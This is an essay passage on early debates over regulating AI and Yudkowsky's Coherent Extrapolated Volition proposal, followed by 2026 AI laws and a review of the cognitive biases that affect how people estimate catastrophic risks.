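Yudkowsky answered within a day. He thought few people wanted to destroy the world, and that the danger came from people doing it by accident. He also argued that no civilisation should fix its values permanently, because its descendants will probably find some of them barbaric. A Friendly AI would therefore need the human ability to improve morally, and its builders would need a method that represented the whole species. Anyone who could give an AI any set of values could give it a fair set, he argued, so nobody had a reason to fight. In his view, people who wanted an AI to make them rich did not understand the problem well enough to succeed. If they had enough computing power to build one anyway, it would kill everyone, including them.

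Yudkowsky gave no evidence that technically skilled people are more likely to be fair. He had already stopped believing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good, but here he came close to believing that sufficiently skilled programmers would be. His stronger point is that a greedy owner and a generous one face the same danger if nobody can yet give a machine the values they intend.

He listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making and rejected them all. They included the assumptions that everyone's AI would improve at about the same rate and that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard denied holding some of these views and defended others. He wrote that important algorithms had never stayed secret for long, and that people already expected government workers to judge the safety of nuclear designs.

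### One enforceable rule

On 26 May Hibbard set out three possible policies: prohibit AI, leave it alone or regulate it. He thought prohibition was impossible, because people would want the benefits and outlaws would build it anyway. He answered several objections to regulation. Inspectors would not need to be cleverer than designers, since the designers would have to convince them that a design was safe. Outlaw projects would lose time hiding their computers and staff. He also thought regulating before anyone had made a real breakthrough would do more harm than good.

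Yudkowsky replied by asking for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. He said he had never heard a supporter of regulation propose one. Eugene Leitl had at least tried on the Extropians list in September 2000, when he wanted to regulate programs that use evolutionary algorithms to alter machine instructions. Samantha Atkins objected that common optimisation techniques also alter machine instructions, and asked Leitl where he would draw the line.

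Hibbard took up the challenge on 29 May, after warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement. Under his rule, any machine that learned and could perform at least *N* operations a second would have to start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value. He guessed that *N* should be about 10^15, which was 25 times the speed of the large computing facility he gave as an example. Harmless learning programs could apply for exemptions. He described several ways to enforce the rule:

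- In the strict version, only a government project, on the model of the Manhattan Project, could build such machines. In the looser version, private projects could obtain licences if they accepted inspectors inside their design teams.
- Chips above a certain power would detect when someone had linked them into a large cluster, and stop working without an inspection certificate. The state could also restrict their sale to inspected computing centres.
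- Police would recruit informers among AI designers, because a large secret project needs many people, and they quarrel.
- Treaties would ban military use of such machines and create an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

Yudkowsky attacked the rule's content, writing that a machine could satisfy it by drugging people or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", an early version of his smiley-face objection. He added that he would prohibit Hibbard's design if he were given to passing regulations. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence".

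The objection about mannequins applies to what Hibbard wanted the law to require, but not to his methods of enforcement. He met the challenge in the sense that a government could use the same licences, inspectors and chip controls to enforce a better rule, or a ban.

His numbers are now out of date, however. He would have kept chips above about 10^11 or 10^12 operations a second off the open market, a limit that would now cover ordinary phones. A single Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the low precision used for training AI. Recent proposals still base limits on operations. Keep the Future Human, which argues for stopping short of superintelligence, proposes global limits on the computing used to train and run AI, with strong verification so that no country has to trust its rivals.

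### The charge of contempt

Hibbard later added that SIAI's side had shown contempt for democracy because they had contempt for the public. They reminded him of the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. He thought movements that claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people always caused misery once they had power.

Hibbard linked to two messages as evidence, but posted only extracts from them. In one, Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra, so Hibbard's faith in them was "touching". In the other, Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

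The charge fits Atkins's message better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky wrote that elections do not make anyone right about a technical question, which is true and not insulting. But Hibbard wanted voters to have power over experts because experts have interests too. He had not claimed that voters were experts themselves. In *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, nine years later, Muehlhauser doubted that the public could make wise decisions about AI, then added that well-educated experts might think just as poorly. Hibbard granted this, but pointed to the successes of the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements.

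### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's nearest thing to an answer was a proposal to give every person alive, including the machine's programmers, an equal say. Yudkowsky (2004) announced it as "Collective Volition" in *Update to Friendly AI theory*. He joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire human species was happy with it. The essay setting out the proposal is now known as *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004).

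Yudkowsky used "volition" for what a person would choose if they knew the facts. In his first example, Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky thought the AI should also work out what people would want if they thought faster, had more of the character they wish they had, and had spent longer growing up together. Suppose Fred plans to murder Steve and believes he is protecting others, when he really just hates him. If Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, the murder is not part of his volition.

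The AI would work out what everyone would want if they knew more, and act where the results agree. For example, suppose a village of 100 people lies beside a marsh. Sixty want the marsh drained because they think its air gives them fevers, ten love it and object strongly, and thirty don't care. The fevers actually come from a polluted well. If the villagers knew this, 45 of the sixty would lose interest in draining the marsh, and the other fifteen would still mildly want it drained for the land. Yudkowsky gave no formula for the strength of a wish, so this example counts a mild wish as 1 and a strong one as 5. Draining the marsh then scores 15 for and 50 against, so the AI leaves it alone. It cleans the well instead, which all 100 would want although none asked for it. In a simple vote, draining the marsh would have won by sixty to ten, and the villagers would have stayed ill.

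Under the essay's rules, a muddled wish shared by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would take less agreement than making something specific happen. But Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules within two days and left both versions in the text. He now wanted the extrapolation to be only a starting point, used first to work out what people would want to replace it with. The replacement might be a constitution, another kind of AI or nothing at all.

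He defended including everyone by imagining that al-Qaeda members were programming the first superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a mistake. He would not advise them to build in their own moral principles, so he could not build in his. He would advise them to include all of humanity, and thought they would give him the same advice.

Yudkowsky discouraged arguments on SL4 about what humanity's volition would turn out to be, because he thought they were fun and distracted people from the technical work. Anyone who wanted to take part in them had to donate to SIAI first, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. People could point out problems with the method without donating.

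### Whose wishes, and what if they conflict?

Someone has to decide whose wishes count before the AI can consult anyone. Yudkowsky proposed starting with the billions of people alive and letting them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Infants and people with Alzheimer's disease are harder cases, because they may have no wish of their own to become normal adults, or to become so again. He preferred to let the majority's wishes affect them. Christian Rovner, one of his questioners, was uncomfortable with this because a majority could then overrule anybody's rights. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish at heart, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to include a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He argued that a collective could later choose to give individuals full control of their own lives, but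 that separate individuals could never agree to return to collective decisions.

This is consistent, but it requires the minority to accept a risk of losing everything to protect humanity from the programmers' errors. A short list of basic protections might carry much less risk than he supposed.

A commenter on the 2012 dialogue thought even an exclusive club would not be so bad. If its members cared slightly about everyone else and gave them 0.001% of the resources, the commenter argued, the result would be incomparably better than extinction. On Bostrom's estimate for the Virgo Supercluster, that share is 100 million stars, or one for every eighty people now alive. But the argument depends on the club's goodwill, and permanent rule by such a club could still be an existential disaster.

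Combining wishes raises a different problem, because there is no agreed scale for comparing how strongly two people want something. In the village, the marsh survives only because a strong wish counts as at least one and a half times a mild one. Below that ratio, the fifteen outweigh the ten. Ignoring strength does not solve the problem either, since the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can simultaneously satisfy a few conditions that most people would consider reasonable.

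Yudkowsky expected many wishes to agree once people knew more. He also thought that hatreds cancel out, as when Israelis and Palestinians want opposite things, while goodwill like Gandhi's extends to everyone and adds up. But if nearly everyone despises the same small group, their hatred adds up too, and he had to hope that knowledge and reflection would remove it.

If humanity's wishes remained too chaotic, the AI was supposed to stop safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky would then let the programmers try up to three plausible definitions of what humanity wants, which would give them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. He thought anyone who needed more tries was incompetent. The programmers could also appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he warned that a good future would horrify us in some ways, just as the America of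 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800, so the judge would have to tell moral progress from disaster when both might be shocking.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the proposal improved on the old guidelines but doubted that the wishes would converge. His best objection was that a safe shutdown stops only one project. Others could go on building superintelligence by other methods, and SIAI had told its supporters to stay out of politics. He could hardly imagine SIAI beating Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Defense Department. If it did, he expected the government to take over its work, as it had tried to suppress an encryption device that the engineer George Davida wanted to patent in 1977. He also accused Yudkowsky of planning a final state for humanity, which was unfair because Yudkowsky had called his method a starting point.

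*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* discusses Karnofsky's 2012 objection about testing. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that releasing an all-powerful machine based on a theory would be the largest bet in the world. The Last Judge provides one check, but only on the machine's own prediction.

### Owners and laws in 2026

Hibbard's forecast about money was, if anything, too cautious. Four companies planned to spend $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At Hibbard's price, that would buy 145 of his computers, though not all of the money goes to AI. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, was the largest AI data center in operation by power capacity, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI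 data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also followed the route Hibbard described. People worried about AI's dangers founded both, then took billions from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google to pay for computing. Their chatbots now hold personal conversations with hundreds of millions of people.

Some duties on developers are now law. Since August 2025 the European Union has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that loosely resembles Hibbard's *N*. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier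 AI Models* (April 2026). The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The measures closest to Hibbard's inspectors are voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press called an agreement to "self-police".

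None of these laws specifies what a machine should value, as Hibbard's rule would have. The companies decide that themselves, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a small model on the results. The votes reflected what participants wanted at the time, and Anthropic did not try to work out what they would want if they knew more.

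## How do people misjudge the probability of a catastrophe?

Voters, officials and companies that make the rules for AI have to judge how likely a catastrophe is. Yudkowsky's chapter on how such judgments go wrong, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, came out in 2008, though he had asked the readers of SL4 to begin with it in June 2006. He took most of his evidence from the heuristics and biases programme. Almost none of it concerned extinction, because nobody had yet done experiments on how people think about existential risks. He reasoned that people who misjudge floods, lawsuits and egg production would misjudge existential risks too.

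This reasoning fails if the experimental results are unreliable, if an error does not carry over to judgments about extinction, or if it makes people exaggerate the danger instead of overlooking it. Yudkowsky assured doubters that psychologists had already tried the obvious variations and found the results robust. He wrote this several years before psychologists began repeating one another's experiments on a large scale, and some of his examples have since held up better than others.

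### What comes to mind

People using the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people guess the reverse because "rope" comes to mind sooner than "park". Tversky and Kahneman (1973) pointed out in *Availability* that common things generally do come to mind more easily than rare ones, so errors like this are the exception.

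In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) looked for errors of this kind by asking people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. People thought accidents killed about as many as disease, which actually killed about sixteen times as many, and wrongly ranked homicide above diabetes and stomach cancer. Two members of the team then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. According to Yudkowsky, people's errors correlated with the newspapers' selective coverage at 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Homicide killed fewer people than suicide, but one local newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often.

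Yudkowsky suggested that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. The study of deaths is odd support for this, since it also found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, which by itself would lead them to overestimate the risk of extinction. His evidence from floods fits better. People on flood plains often refuse insurance even when the government heavily subsidises it, apparently because they treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees make floods less frequent, so people take fewer precautions, and each flood then does so much more damage that average yearly damage rises.

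People also misjudge the risk when they take comfort from humanity's past survival, because only survivors can look back. Even if every century so far had carried a 10% risk of extinction, anyone alive to check the record would find that humanity had survived.

Later research has given little support to the idea that newspaper coverage distorts people's estimates. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles for studies that repeated the 1978 work and measured both media coverage and people's estimates. He found two, with 45 participants in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. In both of these and the original American data, the media gave too much attention to dramatic deaths, such as those from tornadoes and murder, and too little to quiet ones, such as those from diabetes. But people's own estimates showed a reliable distortion of this kind only in the American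 data. When Pachur combined the three data sets, the evidence favoured no such distortion. People seemed to rely on deaths among those they knew and to discount what they had seen in the news.

The newer samples are small, and Pachur compared rankings, which can hide moderate errors. But if he is right, Yudkowsky's conclusion needs a different basis. People who judge a risk by how many people they know who died from it could still underestimate the probability of an extinction, because they know nobody who died in one. It would be harder, though, to argue that people fear, or fail to fear, an AI disaster because of how often they read about one.

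### The drawbridge in Duluth

After something has happened, people tend to think they could have predicted it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Four groups also read an ending, which was different for each group. Fischhoff asked all the students how likely they would have thought each ending from the background alone. Each group gave a substantially higher probability to the ending it had read than any other group did.

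Courts face this hindsight bias whenever they decide whether someone should have foreseen an accident. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides. In one version, a committee in the city of Duluth is deciding whether to pay someone to watch a new drawbridge in winter, when the river is usually frozen and no ships pass. In another, the city has decided not to, a barge and blocks of ice have jammed under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery is suing. Students who heard this version were to find the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood had been above 10%.

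Of the students who did not know about the flood, 76% thought it too unlikely to justify the expense. Of those who knew, 57% found the city negligent for not paying. In a third version, the judge warned the students about hindsight and asked them to consider other ways things could have turned out, but 56% still found the city negligent. Yudkowsky concluded that judges cannot simply instruct juries to avoid the bias.

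That conclusion is a little too strong for a study of this size. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% favoured the precaution beforehand, compared with 56.9% in the two trial groups combined. These figures fit 6 students out of 25 and 29 out of 51. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but a modest benefit from the judge's warning could easily go undetected in groups of about 25. Kamin and Rachlinski themselves cite experiments in which people who considered alternative outcomes showed less bias.

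Jurors may also be making more than one error. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that anyone who causes an accident was careless. Some of the change in jurors' estimates is also reasonable. Suppose a juror thinks the chance of a flood each winter is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, which averages to 11%. A flood in the first winter is ten times as likely under the higher figure, so she should now favour that figure by ten to one, which raises her average to about 18%. The flood is real evidence about the river, but the law asks her to judge the city as if she didn't have it.

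Hindsight bias is one of the better-supported findings in the programme. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found a small to moderate effect overall. Later researchers have replicated Fischhoff's experiment with larger samples.

Since nobody can look back on human extinction, hindsight bias can affect estimates of it only indirectly. Yudkowsky argued that the bias makes past disasters look easy to prevent. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold, and engineers had seen warning signs. But to prevent the accident without hindsight, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious. People who forget this may expect clear warning of the next catastrophe and think that preparing for it will be cheap. This is plausible, but no experiment he cited tested it.

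### Rare and enormous losses

Some risks look safe for years because losses are rare. Yudkowsky describes an investment that has a 98% chance of paying $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. On average it loses $10.20 a time (0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000). But about half of its buyers would go 34 rounds without a loss (0.98^34 ≈ 0.5) and would look like steady winners. The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb calls rare events with huge consequences "Black Swans", and blames people's failure to guard against them mainly on availability and hindsight bias.

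Yudkowsky's main example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that two Nobel laureates in economics helped found. In 1998, after a currency crisis in Asia and a default by Russia, markets moved in ways that were practically impossible according to the fund's model. The fund began losing $100 million a day, and on one day lost over $500 million. It had borrowed about $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own money, so a fall of less than 4% in the value of its holdings was enough to ruin it.

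The founders later spoke of a "10-sigma event", a movement ten standard deviations from the average. If market movements followed a bell curve, one that large would happen on about one day in 10^23. The universe is about 5 × 10^12 days old, so it is much more likely that the model was wrong.

*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, applies the same reasoning to any tiny probability that comes from a calculation. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and a one in a hundred chance of disaster if it does, the total risk is about one in 100,000, or ten thousand times the calculated figure. Such mistakes do happen. The physicists behind the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 expected a yield of four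 to eight megatons and got fifteen, because they had left out a reaction in one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin wrongly concluded from several independent calculations that the Earth was less than 40 million years old.

The hedge fund's failure is a single case and can't be replicated like an experiment. Yudkowsky also chose a fund that had failed, just after warning readers about hindsight. Such chapters leave out funds that took similar risks and survived, so the case shows that brilliant people can trust a bad model, but not how often they do. It also gives no reason to think AI is more dangerous than other technologies. It does undermine the common argument that we can be calm because nothing terrible has happened so far.

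### Linda, the die and the diplomats

Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda to 88 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and demonstrated against nuclear power. The students ranked eight statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

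The students seem to have judged how well each statement matched the description instead of how probable it was. In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman explained heuristics in general in a similar way, saying that people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing the substitution.

A second experiment replaced the personality sketch with a die that had four green faces and two red ones. Someone would roll it twenty times, and students would win $25 if the sequence they had chosen turned up anywhere in the results:

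1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the second sequence. That sequence looks more like rolls of a mostly green die, since a third of its letters are G, compared with a fifth in the first. But the second sequence is the first with an extra G in front, so any rolls that win with the second also win with the first. The first can also appear without the second, either after a red roll or right at the start.

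Each roll has a 2/3 chance of coming up green and a 1/3 chance of coming up red. The chance that five given rolls produce the first sequence is (1/3)^4 × 2/3, or about 0.82%. The extra G in the second sequence multiplies this by another 2/3, which gives about 0.55%. Over twenty rolls, the first sequence appears about 12.5% of the time and the second about 8%.

Experts make the same mistake about their own subjects. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank a patient's likely symptoms. Among answers that directly compared an unlikely symptom alone with the same symptom plus a typical one, an average of 91% ranked the combination as more likely. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union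 would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would also happen. Its average was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

This last result may reflect a failure of imagination rather than logic. The first group may not have thought of Poland, while the second group learned from the question how such a crisis might begin. This is still a serious error for a forecaster, because the first group left out one of the more obvious ways the event could happen.

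Adding detail to a story about the future of AI makes it more convincing but less likely. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, a blog version of this argument, Yudkowsky told readers to count the details that their favourite futurists add to their predictions. Detail can also distort how much people will pay to protect themselves. Business students due to travel to Bangkok were willing to pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and only $7.44 for the whole trip, which included the flights.

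### Seven steps and seven dangers

People also misjudge how probabilities combine. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on marbles drawn from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Half the marbles are red; draw one red | 50% |
| 90% are red; draw red seven times in a row | 48% |
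| 10% are red; draw red at least once in seven tries | 52% |

Most people preferred the seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the one red in seven tries, so they chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the number in front of them, 90% or 10%, and do not move far enough from it.

If each of seven independent draws has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 0.478. If each of seven independent dangers has a 10% chance of striking, the chance of escaping them all is also 0.478, so the chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.478, or 0.522.

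The first calculation applies to detailed stories of doom. Hanson makes this type of argument when he objects that the intelligence explosion needs too many unlikely assumptions. Joe Carlsmith applied the method to the whole problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021. He divided the danger up to 2070 into six steps, from the feasibility of building the relevant systems to the loss of humanity's potential. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each conditional on the earlier steps. No step looks improbable, but their product is about 5%. He later raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

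Detailed reassurances have the same weakness. Yudkowsky imagines someone who sees no need to worry about nanotechnological war because a United Nations commission will develop the technology first, it will keep everyone else from getting it until there is a defensive shield, the shield will stop every accident and attack, and all this will last indefinitely. If five such conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is 41%, and one failure may be enough. The chance of human extinction adds up in a similar way, because any one of many causes could bring it about, including causes nobody has thought of. A person can therefore find every particular extinction scenario unconvincing and still have good reason to worry about the total risk.

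The total may still be small. Seven dangers with a 0.1% chance each add up to only about 0.7%. The figures of 48% and 52% are also correct only if the events are independent. The chance that all seven steps succeed could be as high as 90% if they tend to succeed or fail together, or as low as 30% if each failure makes the others less likely. The chance that at least one danger occurs could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 70%. AI safeguards may well fail together, since one sufficiently capable system could defeat several of them for the same reason.

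Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can mislead people too. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky later called this kind of reasoning the multiple stage fallacy. A writer can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, especially if the writer forgets that a candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than first assumed. Carlsmith's estimate is also sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result from 5% to 12%.

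### The wheel of fortune and the movies

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median answer of 25, and those who saw it stop at 65 gave a median of 45. (Yudkowsky gives the lower number as 15, but Tversky and Kahneman give it as 10.) Paying people for accuracy made no difference. In another test, students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512, respectively, while the correct answer is 40,320.

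This effect, called anchoring, can distort an expert's estimates. Yudkowsky imagines a scientist who has spent thirty years studying an explosive that could wreck the planet if a strong enough radio signal reached it. An official asks how strong the signal would have to be, and the scientist guesses 4,000 terawatts. The official then asks for limits, and she says she is 99% sure that the threshold is above 500 terawatts and 99% sure that it is below 80,000. She reached these limits by adjusting her best guess until the numbers sounded improbable, so they are probably too close together. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first major attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents, used this method of asking for a best guess and then for limits.

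Anchoring has one of the best replication records in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated thirteen findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Their four anchoring questions, on subjects such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, all produced larger effects than the original study had. But the experimenters chose those anchors, so participants could reasonably take them as hints. The evidence is weaker for numbers that people happen to see but don't compare with anything. Yudkowsky also cited an experiment in which a sign reading "Limit 12 per customer" led shoppers to buy more soup. Cornell University later found that its lead author, Brian Wansink, had committed academic misconduct. Journals then retracted more than a dozen of his other papers, so it is safer not to rely on this experiment.

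Yudkowsky also noticed how many news stories about AI cited the *Terminator* movies. He thought reporters treated the movies as a historical case, as if their events had happened once and might happen again. He called this "generalization from fictional evidence". The Extropians had done something similar in 1998, when they argued about superintelligence by asking what the Borg would do.

The experiments don't fully support his claim. They show that a number can shift an estimate, but a film usually supplies no number. It gives its audience characters, motives and possible endings, whose influence may be harder to notice. Someone who has learned about AI from films may argue about whether robots will hate us and never consider a machine that is indifferent to us.

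In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom suggested that people have a "good-story bias". If their sense of what is realistic comes partly from novels and films, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct and nothing replaced it. Such an ending may be far more probable than one in which heroes fight off an army of robots, but few people would pay to see it. If Bostrom is right, fiction leads people to expect a war with machines and to expect humans to win. He suspected that human intuition was biased in this way but had no experiment to support the idea.

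Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake and dismiss the danger because it sounds like science fiction. They are relying on films just as much. An event is neither more nor less likely to happen because a screenwriter thought of it.

### How sure is sure?

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to estimate quantities they could not know exactly, such as the number of eggs the United States produced in a year. For each one, people named a lower limit they were 99% sure was too low and an upper limit they were 99% sure was too high. The true value should then have fallen outside the limits for only 2% of answers, or about 20 out of 1,000, but it did so for 426.

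Stronger wording hardly helped, as people asked for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values were still wrong 38% of the time. Another group received feedback, a long explanation of calibration, and the results of earlier experiments. Its failure rate fell from 34% to 19%, a real improvement but still far above 2%.

People are also too sure when they choose between two answers. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that they were right. At odds of up to three to one, people's accuracy matched their confidence reasonably well. Beyond that, their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy.

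| Odds people gave that they were right | Accuracy those odds imply | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 99.9999% or more | 90% |

Specialists may do no better than other people. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. In a study of 1,531 patients with a cough, doctors who were on average 88% confident of pneumonia were right less than 20% of the time.

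Yudkowsky concluded that when an expert puts a risk at "a million to one" without solid statistics or a well-tested model, the true figure is probably more like twenty to one. He added that this was not an exact conversion, and it is little more than a guess. The people in the table were answering quiz questions with two possible answers, so a random answer would be right half the time. A physicist who has checked whether a particular disaster could happen is in a different position, and most of the disasters anyone could name will not happen.

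The finding counts against extreme confidence on either side. Hanson gives Yudkowsky's scenario much less than a 1% chance, while Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Neither side can check its estimate against a record of similar cases. The experiments don't show which side is closer to the truth, but they suggest that people this confident are wrong more often than they expect.

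Psychologists call people's overconfidence about their own projects the planning fallacy, and Kahneman's textbook team was an example. Roger Buehler and colleagues asked students near the end of a year-long thesis when they realistically expected to finish, and when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. On average the students took 55 days, 22 more than their realistic estimate and seven more than their worst case. In another study, only 45% of students finished by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting.

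Large projects outside the laboratory show the same pattern. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels and found that costs were on average 28% higher than forecast, although they blamed deliberate lowballing more than honest optimism. For AI, the planning fallacy could apply to both safety research and AI development. Safety research will probably take longer than its planners expect, which is alarming if AI is developed on schedule, but AI developers may also underestimate how long their work will take.

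### Did the questions mislead people?

The programme's best-known critic, the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, argued that many of these errors come from the way experimenters ask their questions. In everyday life people learn by counting cases, and a question about the probability of a single event gives them nothing to count. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) he cited a version of the Linda problem in which Klaus Fiedler asked how many of 100 women who fitted the description were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers. The share of people who made the error fell from 91% to 22%.

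Tversky and Kahneman had already found this effect. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both had had one and were over 55. The second percentage cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fit each description, 25% made this error, and only 11% did when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting makes it easier to see that one group contains the other. Gigerenzer took such results as a sign that the original question was at fault.

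Another defence of the students is that they may have interpreted the statements as they would in ordinary conversation. Someone who hears "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the first to mean that she is not a feminist. Dulany and Hilton (1991) argued in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* that people commit a fallacy only if they read the statement as the experimenters intended.

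Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes the usual reply. In one version of the test, each student saw only one of the two statements, among the same five others, and so could not contrast the two. Students still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, at 3.3 on average against 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable. The error in the die bet is also hard to explain by how people interpret conversation, because neither sequence has an obvious second meaning.

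In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, tried to settle part of the dispute with experiments they agreed on in advance, with Barbara Mellers as referee. People still made the error with some of the frequency wordings but not with others, and the two sides continued to disagree about what this meant. In 2010 Gary Charness and colleagues offered a small payment for the right answer to the Linda problem, and only about a third of people working alone got it wrong. Groups of three did much better. The conjunction fallacy is real, but the famous 89% error rate is close to the worst result, and a forecaster can avoid much of the error by working with colleagues and checking whether one event includes another.

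Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting showed in 1991 that some overconfidence also disappears when it is tested differently. People who were too sure of each answer in a quiz could estimate quite well how many they had got right in total. They were not overconfident even about single answers when the questions were drawn at random, for example from pairs of German cities, rather than taken from a set that might contain many trick questions. These findings weaken the evidence in the table of odds above. They weaken the work on limits much less, because people asked for a range that almost certainly contains the truth still tend to give one that is far too narrow.

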